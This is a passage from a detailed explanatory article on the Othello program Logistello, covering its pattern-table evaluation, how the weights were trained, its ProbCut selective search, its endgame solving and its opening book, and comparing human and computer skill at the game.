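| Bottom right | Black disc on the square furthest from the corner and edges, the rest empty | 16402 | −0.3 |
| Total | | | +5.4 |

The other patterns work in the same way. With invented totals for each group, the whole evaluation might be:

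| Group | Lookups | Invented total |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 corners | 4 | +5.4 |
| 2×5 corners | 8 | +2.2 |
| Edges with X-squares | 4 | +1.9 |
| Other rows and columns | 12 | −3.8 |
| Diagonals | 18 | −1.5 |
| Parity | 1 | +0.4 |
| Score | 47 | +4.6 |

Black has the better corners and edges but does worse on the lines through the middle, and the program predicts that Black will win by about five discs. It doesn't need to multiply by weights, because each configuration is either present or absent. After a move, it updates only the entry numbers of the patterns that changed.

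### Mobility without counting moves

IAGO spent most of its evaluation time counting legal moves. Logistello could do without the count because every capture takes place along a line, and the tables cover the lines. Suppose the third row looks like this:

```
     a b c d e f g h
  3  B B B W W . . .
```

Black can capture two discs by playing f3, while White can't capture any along this row. The table has an entry for this arrangement. If players with such a row usually do well, the entry's weight will be high, even though nobody has given the program a definition of a legal move. The row also has a white disc beside an empty square, which is the kind of information IAGO used for potential mobility.

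The patterns include all 38 lines long enough for a capture. The edge patterns contain the four edges, the 3×3 corner patterns contain the four diagonals of three squares, and the other 30 lines have their own tables. The tables therefore include every legal move. Their sum only approximates mobility, because a move that captures along two lines appears in two tables, whereas IAGO would have counted it once.

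The corner and edge patterns do the same for stability. If Black holds a1, b1, c1, a2, a3 and b2, White can never flip any of them. All six lie within one 3×3 corner, so the fillings that contain them will get high weights if stable discs help to win games. IAGO had to test each disc separately and missed many stable ones. These patterns also show how many squares are empty near a corner, where parity often matters late in the game.

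A 3×3 corner includes parts of two edges, so its table can partly overcome a limitation of IAGO, which scored each edge separately. But no pattern covers the whole board, so the sum of the table values can't account for a formation whose value depends on distant discs, or for a region of empty squares that extends beyond any one pattern.

### Millions of training positions

To set the weights, Buro needed many positions with known results. Games between strong players leave out the most basic lessons. Strong players rarely give away a corner for nothing, so their games contain little evidence of how much a corner is worth.

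For the earlier version of Logistello, Buro used about 60,000 games that Logistello and the program Rev had played over two years. The games started from all possible seven-move openings, most of which favoured one side. The programs had only five to ten minutes per game and sometimes made serious mistakes, such as losing corners, which made the games more useful for learning.

As with BILL, each position's label was the final result of its game. Buro reduced the number of wrong labels by having the programs solve the last 20 moves exactly. He also used newer versions of Logistello to find obvious errors in the collection, and corrected the games. Where several games passed through the same position, he worked backwards from their results. If any recorded move led to a win, the position counted as a win, even if a player in another game had made a mistake from there.

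Buro also pointed out in *From Simple Features to Sophisticated Evaluation Functions* (1998) that a program looking at every move scores many absurd positions that would never arise between sensible players. If the training positions come only from real games, the weights may be unreliable in exactly the positions the program has to reject. He suggested picking training positions at random from the program's own searches.

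Most moves in a search are bad, so the player whose turn comes next is usually ahead. Training on these positions would give the weights an artificial bonus for being on move. Buro corrected this by also adding the position after the best move, with the opposite score.

A program can label these positions in stages, starting from the end of the game. It first solves endgame positions exactly and fits the weights for the last stage. It then labels positions from the stage before by searching ahead and scoring the results with those weights, and so on back towards the opening.

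The training set for the 1997 method had several million positions, which Buro produced mainly by having Logistello play itself. The number was 11 million in the 1998 paper and 17 million by 2002. Each position's label was either the result with best play or an estimate of it.

Rosenbloom had also tuned IAGO by having it play itself, and all its versions shared the same blind spots. Logistello was less vulnerable to this problem because it could solve a large part of the game exactly. The labels for those positions did not depend on its own evaluations, although the labels for earlier positions still did, at least partly.

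### Fitting the weights

The best weights are those whose scores come closest to the labels. Buro measured how far off they were by least squares:

```
  E(w) = (r1 - e(p1))² + (r2 - e(p2))² + ... + (rN - e(pN))²
```

N is the number of training positions, p1 is the first of them, r1 is its label and e(p1) is its score under the current weights, w. Because the formula squares the errors, one error of ten discs counts as much as a hundred errors of one disc.

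There are too many weights to calculate directly, so the program adjusts them in small steps. It starts with every weight at zero and scores all the positions. Then, for each configuration, it finds the average error in the positions that contain it and changes the weight slightly to reduce that error. Suppose positions with a particular corner configuration turn out, on average, three discs better than predicted. With a step size of one hundredth, the weight for that configuration rises by 0.03. The program then scores every position again with the new weights.

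Using the average error instead of the total is important. If the program used the total, the weight for a configuration found in 100,000 positions would change a thousand times as fast as the weight for one found in 100. The weights for uncommon configurations would still be far from their proper values when the process stopped.

In Buro's 1998 paper, the fit took 250 rounds and about 30 hours on a PC with a 333 MHz Pentium II processor.

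The patterns determine the number of weights. Each stage has 167,265 table entries, but many are mirror images of each other and share a weight. A row, for example, has the same value read from either end. That leaves 113,877 different weights for each stage, or about 1.48 million for all 13. This matches the 1.5 million that Buro gave in 1998 and 2002. His 2000 article gives 1.2 million, which may leave out configurations that were too rare to use.

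### Rare configurations

With so many weights, the fit can easily reflect coincidences. Suppose an unusual 2×5 corner pattern occurs twice in the training set, and Black happens to win both games by 40 discs for unrelated reasons. The fit would give that pattern a large bonus, and the program might then try to reach it.

The 11 million positions cover the table's 59,049 entries unevenly. An empty corner is extremely common early in the game, while many other fillings hardly ever occur. If the positions were spread evenly over the 13 stages, each stage would have about 846,000. Each position has eight 2×5 corners, so each entry would then occur about 115 times per stage on average.

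Buro's solution depended on how often a configuration occurred in a stage. If it occurred about 20 times or more, its weight could safely be fitted normally. If it occurred about four times or fewer, its weight was zero, so it had no effect on the score. For counts in between, the program could combine neighbouring stages until it had enough examples.

Zero is a cautious choice, but it can be badly wrong. A corner configuration may be rare because it is so bad that good players avoid it, and the program would then treat it as harmless. In July 1997, the month before the match, Buro generated extra positions with rare configurations to fill gaps in the tables, which improved the evaluation. In 2002 he still listed a better treatment of rare configurations among his plans for future work.

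### Why Buro replaced the earlier version

Logistello's first evaluation function was a conventional one like IAGO's, with a handful of features and weights that Buro set by hand.

By 1993 Buro had replaced the hand-set weights with two calculations. First, he estimated the value of each pattern filling separately, from how often players won when it was on the board. This method, called naive Bayes, treats each piece of evidence as independent of the rest. He then used logistic regression to weight each whole pattern and two separate mobility measures. Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the recorded wins and losses most likely. Unlike BILL's method, it doesn't assume that features follow a bell curve, so he could also use it for features with only a few possible values, such as parity.

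The tables now came from data, but the patterns overlap. The square a1 belongs to six of them: two edges, two 2×5 corners, one 3×3 corner and one long diagonal. Suppose holding a corner is worth 12 discs. If a program estimates each table separately, all six will include those 12 discs, and adding them will count the corner as 72 discs.

Logistic regression could reduce this total only by scaling down whole tables. If it divided every value in all six tables by six, the corner would again be worth 12 discs, but a six-disc weakness that appeared only in the edge table would count as one disc.

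The new method of March 1997 fitted all the entries together. The six entries that contain the corner can then share its value, at two discs each, while the edge weakness keeps its full value of six discs. Buro used the same patterns and training positions and removed the mobility measures, yet the program improved by about as much as if it had searched two plies deeper.

Buro thought mobility had a large weight in the old version partly because it made up for poor table values. The line patterns already contained information about mobility, but the old calculation could not use it properly. The new version showed that a program could be very strong without separate mobility measures. Because Buro removed them and changed the fit at the same time, the result doesn't show exactly what effect removing them had.

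After the match, Buro also tried three larger patterns of 16 squares each. A full table for one of them would need 43 million entries, so he kept only the fillings that occurred at least 75 times in the training set, about 88,000 for each pattern. Adding one of these patterns made the program 11% slower, but the new version scored 55.8% in 434 games against the old one. Adding all three scored only 54.3%, so the extra knowledge from the other two did not make up for the further loss of speed.

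### What later engines use

Most of the leading Othello programs of 2025 and 2026 still use pattern tables. Yamana writes in *Egaroucid Technical Explanation* that Edax, one of the strongest programs, uses Logistello's method almost unchanged. His own program, Egaroucid, also uses it.

Egaroucid differs from Logistello mainly in scale. It adds up 64 pattern values and has 60 stages, one for each move, instead of 13. Yamana fitted its weights to 1.8 billion positions. Like Buro, he includes every line of three or more squares because the lines contain information about legal moves. Egaroucid 6 also had patterns of legal moves, but Yamana removed them from version 7 to make it faster. After he revised the training data, version 7 was about as strong as version 6.

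Yamana also tested a small neural network of a type that works well in chess and shogi. Its predictions were wrong by about 5.4 discs on average, compared with 3.5 for the pattern tables. He had tried only one simple design and thought the idea deserved more work. His results suggest that tables have limits too. Egaroucid's errors on new positions grew after move 20, possibly because its model was too small for the game's complexity.

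Neural networks can work in Othello. Egaroucid's website lists FOREST, a program that combines alpha-beta search with a neural network, and describes its evaluation as very accurate. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a search guided by a neural network scored only 0.5% to 2.7% against Egaroucid's lowest level. But that network was part of a general method for many games, so its result is weak evidence about the best networks designed for Othello.

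Some programmers use neural networks to make the tables. The tables in a modern program typically hold 10 to 40 million numbers, according to Yamana and Hoshino (2026), in *Compressing the Evaluation Function With Small-Scale Deep Learning on Othello*. They trained a small network for each pattern so that the networks' outputs added up to the correct score for each training position. This matched the full tables' performance with about 0.45% of the data. With 6.4% of the data, the program played better than with the original tables, and a program built with this method beat Edax 4.6. When the program starts, the networks fill in a table value for every possible pattern, and during the game the program looks up these values as Logistello did.

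## How Logistello searched, finished games and built its openings

In a game with 30 minutes per player, the 1997 version of Logistello looked 10 to 15 plies ahead along every line in the middle game and 18 to 23 plies ahead along selected lines. IAGO had averaged 6.3 plies and BILL about eight. With 22 to 26 squares still empty, Logistello could work out who would win, and one or two plies later it could work out the exact score.

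Buro gave these figures for a PC with a 200 MHz Pentium Pro processor. Logistello had four times as long for each game against Murakami. Buro estimated that two extra plies are equivalent to a speed-up of about ten times, so the extra time let Logistello search only a little over one ply deeper.

Faster computers account for part of the improvement since IAGO. Logistello also skipped many lines that an ordinary alpha-beta search would have examined.

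### Predicting a deep search from a shallow one

Even alpha-beta search spends most of its time on moves a good player would never consider. A program can save that time by skipping moves it predicts are irrelevant, but a wrong prediction may make it miss the best move.

The checkers program Chinook already made guesses of this kind. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, if Chinook was behind in pieces and a short search found no way to recover, it stopped searching that line. The same rule would fail in Othello, where having fewer discs is often an advantage. Buro (1995) introduced ProbCut, which relies on the program's own scores and can work in any game.

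ProbCut uses a short search to predict the result of a longer one. If the evaluation function is reasonably good, the two results are usually close. Buro had Logistello search a large number of positions to both depths, then fitted a straight line to the pairs of scores:

```
  deep score = a × shallow score + b + error
```

Here a is the slope of the line and b corrects for any constant difference between the search results at the two depths. The error averages zero and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, which measures how far off the predictions usually are.

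During a search, the program keeps two limits, α and β. The player to move can already get a score of α by choosing differently earlier on, and the opponent can already hold that player to β. Only a score between the two can affect the final choice. After the short search, ProbCut drops the position if the predicted score is far enough outside the limits:

```
  a × shallow score + b  ≥  β + t × σ
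  or
  a × shallow score + b  ≤  α - t × σ
```

The number t sets the required confidence. A larger t makes mistakes rarer but saves less time.

Suppose a is 1, b is 0.5 and σ is four discs, and the program uses a t of 1.5. The safety margin is then 1.5 × 4 = 6 discs. If α is +2 and β is +6, the program drops positions with a predicted score of at least +12 or at most −4:

| Shallow score | Predicted deep score | What the program does |
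|---|---|---|
| +13 | +13.5 | Drops the position as too good for the opponent to allow |
| +10 | +10.5 | Makes the deep search |
| +1 | +1.5 | Makes the deep search |
| −7 | −6.5 | Drops the position as too bad to choose |

A shallow score of +10 is already above β, but the prediction is too uncertain to rely on. At +13, the predicted score is 7.5 discs above β, or nearly 1.9 standard deviations, so the deep score would also be above β about 97% of the time. For a position that only just passes the test, the figure is 93%.

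In this example, the program only has to determine whether the shallow score is at least +11.5 or at most −4.5, rather than its exact value. It can do this with the quick zero-window searches that BILL also used.

In the first version of ProbCut, a four-ply search predicted the result of an eight-ply one. Logistello made this check only at positions with eight plies left to search, so in a 12-ply search it checked the positions four plies ahead. If searching two plies deeper takes ten times as long, an eight-ply search takes about 100 times as long as a four-ply one. Two unsuccessful checks therefore add only about 2% to the time for the eight-ply search, while a successful check saves nearly all of that time.

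Fitting the line gives a, b and σ, but not the best value of t. Buro found that value by playing selective versions of the program against a full-width version, which used ordinary alpha-beta search (Buro 2002, *Multi-ProbCut Search*). He suggests trying values from 0.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.1. The best value for Logistello was about 1.5, and about 1.0 was almost as good.

With t at 1.5, the ProbCut version scored 74% in a 70-game tournament against the full-width version. If Buro also used this tournament to choose t, the figure may be slightly too high, because he would have favored settings that got lucky. But the score is about four standard deviations above the 50% expected from two equal programs, so luck cannot explain most of the margin.

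### Checking at several depths

In October 1996 Buro added Multi-ProbCut, which makes these checks at many depths instead of one. Its longest predictions used a five-ply search to estimate the result of a 17-ply one. It can check the same line more than once. Jiang and Buro, in *First Experimental Results of ProbCut Applied to Chess*, give the example of a program that uses a four-ply search to predict the result of an eight-ply one, and a three-ply search to predict the result of a five-ply one. If the first check fails with eight plies left, the program searches on normally, but it can check again three plies later, with five left, and drop some of the positions it has reached.

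Multi-ProbCut can also use a different t at each stage of the game. Logistello used 1.0 in the opening and 1.5 in the middle game, so it dropped lines more readily in the opening. The check searches deepened one ply at a time, so if a position was already hopeless after one or two plies, the program could drop it without completing the longer checks.

Jiang and Buro switch the method off inside the check searches. Otherwise the program would base its predictions on other predictions, and its real search depth could fall sharply.

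Buro compared the versions in matches against each other:

| Version | Opponent | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbCut | Full-width search | 70 | 74% |
| Multi-ProbCut | ProbCut | 140 | 72% |
| Multi-ProbCut | Full-width search | Not stated | About 80% |
| Multi-ProbCut with 4% of the time | Full-width search | Not stated | About even |

Buro found that, given equal time, Multi-ProbCut searched selected lines five to seven plies deeper than full-width search did. Those extra plies helped less than the same number along every line would have. Using Multi-ProbCut was as good as making a full-width program 25 times faster, which would let that program search a little under three plies deeper.

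By the same measure, the new evaluation function of March 1997 was worth about two plies. Selective search therefore contributed at least as much as the new way of fitting the tables. The two gains are not independent, though, because a poor evaluation function makes the predictions less accurate, which increases σ and means the program can drop fewer positions.

The scores in the table also do not combine as the chess rating formula predicts. Given 74% in the first test and 72% in the second, Multi-ProbCut should have scored about 88% against full-width search, but it scored 80%. Buro may have used different evaluation functions in the tests. A change also often helps more against one opponent than another, and all these opponents were versions of Logistello. None of the tests measured how much selective search helped against a person.

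Keyano, a program by Mark Brockington of the University of Alberta, provides independent evidence that the method worked. It regularly finished near the top of computer tournaments. Brockington (1997) reports in *Keyano Unplugged* that he developed a similar method himself, as did Martin Piotte and Louis Geoffroy, who wrote Hannibal. Keyano predicted the result of a full search from one of half the depth, with a smaller safety margin than Logistello's original 1.5 standard deviations. As a result, it routinely searched four plies deeper. This version clearly beat both a version with single-depth ProbCut and one with no selective search.

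Andersson (1999), in a post to the Computer Chess Club, described the same approach in his Othello program Zebra. He measured the usual difference between shallow searches and deep searches of up to 14 plies at every stage of the game. Searching that deeply without shortcuts was practical because Othello has few moves per position, between six and 18 in top games.

### Why the method suited Othello

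ProbCut helped much less in chess. Jiang and Buro added it to Crafty, a strong chess program by Robert Hyatt, and found that the simple version made no clear difference. With Multi-ProbCut, Crafty scored 59.4% in 64 games against the original, far less than Logistello's 80%.

One reason is that Crafty already had another way to drop unpromising lines. Many chess programs run a short search as if a player had passed. If the player is still doing well, a real move would probably do at least as well, so the program can stop searching that line. This does not work in Othello, where passing is often better than moving, as in Rose's experiment with WZebra. When Jiang and Buro removed the passing method from both versions of Crafty, the one with ProbCut won 40–24.

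The other reason they give is that a short search is more likely to make a serious mistake in chess. In Crafty's middle games, the errors in predicting eight-ply scores from four-ply searches had a standard deviation of 0.82 pawns. At a t of 1.5, the program could drop a position only if its score was more than a pawn outside the limits, and checks that strict did not make Crafty any faster.

### The rest of the middle-game search

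Like BILL, Logistello deepened its search one ply at a time and used killer tables and a hash table. It also used shallow searches to order moves. The hash table held about two million positions, each with the best move found and limits on the score. In December 1996 Buro improved this table and reduced the search time by 15% to 40%, depending on the position.

Logistello also had what Buro called a corner quiescence search. A quiescence search continues past the normal depth until a position is settled enough to score reliably, and Logistello's version concentrated on the corners. This dealt with a problem IAGO had at Santa Cruz, where it rated a position highly just before losing a corner. Logistello also kept searching during its opponent's turns. Buro does not report how much either feature strengthened the program.

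### Solving the endgame

IAGO could usually find the winner with about 15 moves left, and BILL could solve the game at about the same stage. Logistello could do this seven to eleven moves earlier, a large improvement because each extra move multiplies the computation needed.

This was partly because Logistello examined positions faster in the endgame, at about 480,000 a second on the same Pentium Pro, three times as many as in the middle game. An endgame solver counts the discs on a full board, so it does not have to look up dozens of patterns for each position at the end of its search.

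Buro lists several other tricks that good Othello programs used, including not turning over discs on the last move. Suppose Black has 30 discs and White has 33, and Black's final move captures five. The program can add six to Black's total and subtract five from White's to get 36–28, without changing the board. This saves a lot of time because so many of the positions in an endgame search are at the end of the game.

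The program also stored the board as two 64-bit numbers, one for each colour, with one bit per square. Shifting the bits in one of these numbers moves every disc of that colour one square in the same direction, so the program could look for captures from many discs at once instead of checking each square in turn.

Programs also used their middle-game evaluation to decide which endgame moves to try first. This affected how quickly the program found the final answer, but not the answer itself. In May 1995 Buro added a new way of ordering the search, intended to solve close positions faster.

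If the program starts an exact search too early, it may run out of time before it finds the winning move, and an unfinished search gives little information about the moves it has not reached. Buro therefore added a selective endgame search called EndCut, which applies the idea behind ProbCut to the final result. At certain points in the search, EndCut uses a short middle-game search to predict the final score. It drops positions whose predicted score is far enough from the result it is testing and solves the rest.

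EndCut then repeats the search with a higher level of confidence. If the predictions have a standard deviation of five discs and a line appears to lose by eight, a first search with a margin of one standard deviation drops the line as lost. A later search with a margin of two standard deviations, or ten discs, keeps the line and may find that it wins. This is probably why Logistello's predicted result changed several times in its second game against Nakajima.

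Logistello switched to EndCut when the number of discs on the board plus the depth of its middle-game search reached 61, three short of a full board. This usually happened with 26 or 27 moves left. In Buro's experience, EndCut found the result of most positions with high confidence, though without proof, at least four plies earlier than an ordinary solver.

Buro did not publish a match between versions with and without EndCut, so it is hard to say how many games EndCut won for Logistello. He thought solving a position before the opponent was a big advantage. Brockington disagreed for games between top programs, which usually solved the endgame within a move or two of each other. He thought reaching a winning position mattered much more.

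A game from the Paderborn tournament of October 1996 supports Brockington's view. Keyano reached a winning endgame against Logistello for the first time, but failed to win because of a typing error in the code that connected it to a library for searching on several processors. If Keyano had played correctly, Logistello's endgame solver could not have saved the game. Logistello won the tournament with 17½ points to Hannibal's 17.

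But Brockington made an exception for players whose endgame skill differed vastly, as Logistello's and Murakami's did. The solver therefore probably helped Logistello much more against Murakami than against Hannibal or Keyano.

### An opening book that learns from defeats

Unlike IAGO, Logistello had an opening book. By the 1990s many programs played on the Internet Othello Server day and night, often against the same opponents. A program that always chose the same moves could lose the same game repeatedly, because an opponent who had beaten it could repeat the winning moves.

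A program can partly solve this by copying its opponent. If it loses as Black, it can play the opponent's winning moves the next time it has White. An opponent that never changes its play will eventually face its own moves, so even a weaker program can do well against it. But copying does not provide a better move for the losing side.

Logistello looked for that move in a book organized as a tree. Each game added a branch, with its result at the end. At every position along the branch, the program also evaluated the moves that nobody had played from there and added the best one with its score. It then worked backwards from the ends of the branches, as in an ordinary search, choosing the highest score for Black on Black's turns and the lowest score for Black on White's turns.

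Suppose Logistello, playing Black, begins with f5, White answers d6 and Black plays c5. Black eventually loses by six discs. For brevity, the example combines everything after the third move into a single result. The scores are invented and show Black's margin in discs.

The program needs no alternative to Black's first move, because all four possibilities are mirror images. For White's reply, it finds that the best unplayed move is f6, with an estimated score of +1. For Black's second move, it finds c3, with an estimate of −2. This is a better choice than c5, so the program will answer c3 the next time White plays d6.

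Suppose it does so and wins by four discs. The real result replaces the estimate for c3, and the program adds c4, the best move that is still untried:

| Line | Score after the first game | Score after the second game |
|---|---|---|
| f5, d6, c5 | −6 (played) | −6 (played) |
| f5, d6, c3 | −2 (estimate) | +4 (played) |
| f5, d6, c4 | Not in the book | −3 (estimate) |
| f5, f6 | +1 (estimate) | +1 (estimate) |
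| Best score for Black after f5, d6 | −2 | +4 |
| Score of the whole opening | −2 | +1 |

As Black, Logistello will now repeat c3 if the opponent allows it. As White, it will no longer play d6, because Black has a good answer. It will try f6, which gives Black only one disc instead of four, even though it has never played it.

The program could also extend the book between games. The best line for both sides now ends at f6, where the book has only an estimate, so the program analyses that position next. If further play shows that f6 is worse for White than estimated, the score rises and the program may choose another reply.

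By 1997 the book contained about 23,000 games, and several machines worked on it all day. Buro had changed it in July 1995 so that Logistello aimed for the best score at the point where it left the book, and in May 1996 he added some randomness to its choices. He later published about 37,000 lines. In each, at least the last 24 moves contained no mistake that changed who should win, so a late blunder would not make a good opening look bad.

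Keyano's opening book, based on a method from Jean Delteil's program Spock, accounted for positions that players can reach through many orders of moves. A new result for such a position has to change the scores along every route back to the start. The program needs to search again only when the score of a position's best move falls, because another move that it had ignored might then be better.

Buro did not measure how much the book added to Logistello's strength, but he reported that long self-play sessions had exposed flaws in some popular openings. An incomplete book contributed to Logistello's loss to Eclipse in a decisive game at a 1995 tournament. The operator had started Logistello with a book in which several lines had no scores. Eclipse won all six of its games and the tournament. Two weeks later, Logistello played Eclipse in a 12-game match and, according to *Tournament Results*,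 won seven games and drew the other five.

A book also saves the program time for later in the game. In the second game against Nakajima, Logistello was still playing from its book at move 29. It normally began its selective endgame search after move 33 or 34, so in a game like that it needed its ordinary middle-game search for only two or three of its own moves.

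## An easy game for machines, or a hard game for people?

Programs may have overtaken the best Othello players early because the game is easy for computers or hard for people. Buro gave both reasons in *Frequently asked questions about the match*. He called Othello "simpler than chess - at least for computers", and thought people find it harder to think ahead in Othello than in chess. In the discussion that Althoefer started after the match, Scott also mentioned the programs' exact endgame play and people's trouble seeing far ahead.

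Both reasons could be true. If the champions lost only because Othello suits computers, they could still have played almost perfectly, but if they lost because people play it poorly, they should have given up many discs compared with perfect play.

### Fewer moves and a fixed end

Buro compared his program with Deep Blue, which had beaten Kasparov at chess three months earlier:

| | Othello (Logistello) | Chess (Deep Blue) |
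|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in a typical position | About 10 | About 35 |
| Length of a game | 60 plies | Can be much longer |
| Search depth along every line | 13 plies or more | 13 plies or more |
| Positions examined per second | 160,000 | Over 200 million |
| Result against the champion | 6–0 | 3½–2½ |

The two programs searched to about the same depth, but Deep Blue had to examine about 1,250 times as many positions a second because chess has more legal moves. With perfect move ordering, a 13-ply alpha-beta search examines about 11 million positions (10⁷ + 10⁶) if each position has ten legal moves, and about 66 billion (35⁷ + 35⁶) if each has 35. At the speeds in the table, Logistello would take a little over a minute to do the first search, and Deep Blue would take five and a half minutes to do the second. Neither program ordered its moves perfectly, but the difference in legal moves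 is roughly why an ordinary PC could search Othello as deeply as special-purpose chips searched chess.

Othello is an enormous game, with about 10²⁸ possible positions and 10⁵⁸ possible games according to *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023). But every move fills a square, so a program can calculate the rest of the game exactly once few enough squares are left. Logistello could usually find the winner with 22 to 26 squares left, so it played roughly the last two-fifths of the game without having to judge positions. Scott pointed out that a person would call this stage the late middle game.

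Chess has no such countdown, because pieces can move back and forth without bringing the end any closer. Programs can look up perfect play only when very few pieces remain. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), a study of mistakes by chess players, could therefore cover only positions with six pieces or fewer.

### Picturing the board after a move

Murakami thought one feature made Othello exceptionally difficult for people, which was that a single move can change so much of the board. In his most extreme example, Black plays in the corner at a8 and turns over 18 discs, six along each of three lines. The diagram leaves out all the other discs:

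```
     a b c d e f g h
  1  B . . . . . . B
  2  W . . . . . W .
  3  W . . . . W . .
  4  W . . . W . . .
  5  W . . W . . . .
  6  W . W . . . . .
  7  W W . . . . . .
  8  . W W W W W W B
```

Most moves turn over far fewer discs, but even a small capture can change which moves are open to both players. An ordinary chess move changes only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it reaches. An Othello player looking ahead has to remember the colour of every disc after each move, and if they forget one, the next move they plan may be illegal. Murakami wrote that even experienced players count on a move that turns out not to exist, or miss that a move also captures in another direction.

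A program does not have this problem because it stores the whole board after each move. Murakami compared this to letting a person try out moves on a second board during the game, which the rules forbid.

During the match he was checking several lines 10 to 15 plies ahead, which he considered about the limit for a human player. That is deeper than IAGO's average of 6.3 plies in 1981, so lack of depth was not why people were losing. They could follow only a few lines, chosen by judgement, while a program could also check the lines that looked bad.

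This matters most near the end, when the winning move often looks bad. By 1981, IAGO could usually tell which moves won with about 15 squares empty. Murakami, a later world champion, called it "nearly impossible" for a person to find the best move with 15 left.

Murakami's semi-final at the 1996 world championship shows how this affected a top player. In the first game he saw the winning move, b7, but it gave his opponent an edge, so he greedily played g6 instead and lost 33–31. In the third game, with seven squares left and less than two minutes on his clock, he could not calculate any line. Then g7 came to him "as if it had been an oracle". It looked terrible because it gave away another edge, but it was the only winning move.

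Players still describe the game in similar terms. According to a 2026 article on the World Othello Federation's website, when games start from randomly chosen openings, the only correct move is sometimes so counter-intuitive that practically nobody would find it. Affatigato (2026), in *How Many Moves Ahead do I Need to Calculate to Play Othello*, writes that calculating every move would exhaust a player, so people mostly rely on patterns they recognise and save calculation for critical moments. But he says the same of chess, and begins with a chess grandmaster who claimed that he usually calculated no moves ahead. Relying on judgement does not in itself make people worse at Othello than at chess.

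### How experts remember positions

Wolff, Mitchell and Frey (1984) found in *Perceptual Skill in the Game of Othello* that Othello experts remember positions in much the same way as chess masters. This suggests that the discs' changing colours do not keep people from learning Othello as they learn chess. Peter Frey, the third author, also organised the Northwestern and Santa Cruz tournaments.

Three experiments compared expert Othello players with people who did not play the game. In the first, both groups tried to recall arrangements of discs. The experts did better when the arrangement was a meaningful game position, but no better when it was random. In the second, the experts learned a sequence of moves from a game much faster than the non-players. In the third, the experts and non-players divided a position into different clusters of discs.

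Earlier chess research had produced similar results. The usual explanation is that experts store thousands of small, familiar arrangements, called chunks, and remember a position as a few chunks instead of many separate pieces. Wolff and his colleagues concluded that people organise their skill in Othello and chess in similar ways.

The result for random positions may need correcting. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 28 samples from games, music, programming and other fields. Experts usually kept a modest advantage even with random material, probably because a few familiar chunks turn up by chance. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for unpublished studies with weaker results, an effect that a single experiment could easily miss.

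The three experiments give little direct support to the idea that Othello is harder for people than chess, because they did not compare the two games. Recalling a still position also does not test the difficulty Murakami described, keeping track of colours as they change. Learning a sequence of moves comes closer to testing it, and the experts had a clear advantage there. People can evidently learn to see an Othello board well. If they still play badly, the cause is more likely to be difficulty calculating future positions, or a lack of good knowledge to learn from.

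### A game with little theory

Othello players had little to learn from in 1981. The game had been on sale for only eight years, while chess players had centuries of recorded games and analysis to study.

Mitchell (1984), in *Context Dependencies in Features Used to Evaluate States*, tested how reliable the accepted wisdom about the new game was. He collected 29 features from expert players' articles and from three programs, including IAGO and ODIN. He measured them in positions from 135 games between experts and 131 between novices, taking one early, one middle and one late position from each game. He judged who was ahead by the result of the game, an eight-ply search by ODIN and, for the late positions, a search to the end of the game.

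Some of the features were misleading. Several programs gave a bonus for edge discs that the opponent could not immediately capture. Early in the experts' games, the player with more of these discs tended to be worse off, and late in their games the feature had no predictive value. Having more of these discs was a good sign only late in novices' games.

Most programs also penalized a player for being able to move next to a corner. Mitchell found that players who had such moves available tended to be winning, and this tendency grew stronger later in the game. Such a player has extra moves in reserve and may never need to use them, so the finding does not show that the moves themselves were good.

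More elaborate knowledge did not always help. One feature, which used over 30 patterns around a corner to estimate who would capture it, predicted results less well than a simple count of the discs beside empty corners.

These correlations do not show what would happen if a player followed different advice, but they suggest that experts in the early 1980s still misunderstood parts of the game. Their misunderstandings would have made them easier for a program to beat. They would also have held back the programs, because programmers built the same beliefs into their formulas. Programs gained the advantage only when they began to learn from the results of games, as BILL and Logistello did.

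Human opening theory was still incomplete in the 1990s. According to Murakami, there are more than five million ways to play the first ten moves. Top players had analysed some openings for 20 or 30 moves, but had checked only the lines that looked promising. Logistello's games against itself produced many effective openings that people had overlooked or dismissed. Murakami wrote that it was very hard for a person even to finish the opening in an equal position against the program.

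### How many discs champions lose

In 2023, Takizawa proved by computer that perfect play by both sides in Othello leads to a draw, so mistakes can now be measured exactly. The size of a mistake is the number of discs by which it worsens the best final margin a player can still get. The winning margin is the total size of the loser's mistakes minus that of the winner's. A player who loses 40–24 has therefore made mistakes totaling at least 16 discs, and more if the winner also made some.

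This gives a minimum cost for the losing side of every game between champions, without any engine analysis:

| Event | Losing player | Margins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 world final | Cerf | 18, 36 | 27 |
| 1980 world final | Mimura | 24, 22 | 23 |
| 1996 world final | Nicolet | 37, 6 | 21.5 |
| 1997 match with Logistello | Murakami | 32, 32, 12, 46, 12, 10 | 24 |

Over the six games from world finals, the losers' mistakes lost them at least 24 discs a game on average, or about 0.8 discds for each of their 30 or so moves. These were among the best players in the world, so a program could play much better than people did. IAGO's exact analysis of the 1980 final also showed large errors, averaging 1.6 discs a move over the last fifteen moves.

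The figures probably make champions look somewhat worse than they were. They include only the losing side, and a player who is behind may take risks that turn a small loss into a large one. They also don't measure how accurately the winners played. Logistello stood out because it won every game against Murakami. Its average winning margin was almost the same as in finals between people.

Nobody appears to have published an average loss per move for a large collection of champions' games. The nearest figures come from an undergraduate project in Japan. Ito (2019), in *オセロAIの棋譜解析を用いたプレイヤーのレーティング推定*, used an Othello engine to find the average cost of players' moves, presumably in discs, and compared it with their ratings:

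| Player's rating | Average loss per move | Rating predicted from the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2168 | 0.46 | 2077 |
| 1377 | 1.07 | 1760 |
| 1074 | 2.43 | 1053 |

At 0.46 discs a move, the strongest of the three would lose about 14 discs over a game of 30 moves. The fitted formula was:

```
  rating = 2316.3 - 520.63 × average loss per move
```

The losses accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in ratings, but the prediction for the middle player was wrong by 383 points. *Rating Estimation of Players by analysing Game Records* (Hamano and Matsubara, 2018) had also reported little success with this approach, using games by ten players.

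Extending the line to the champions would be a mistake. It gives a perfect player a rating of 2316, only 148 points above the best player in the table. By the standard chess rating formula, a perfect player would then score just 70% against the best player in the table, which is hard to believe when programs beat the world champion 6–0. Near the top, a small reduction in average loss must raise a player's rating by much more than the line predicts.

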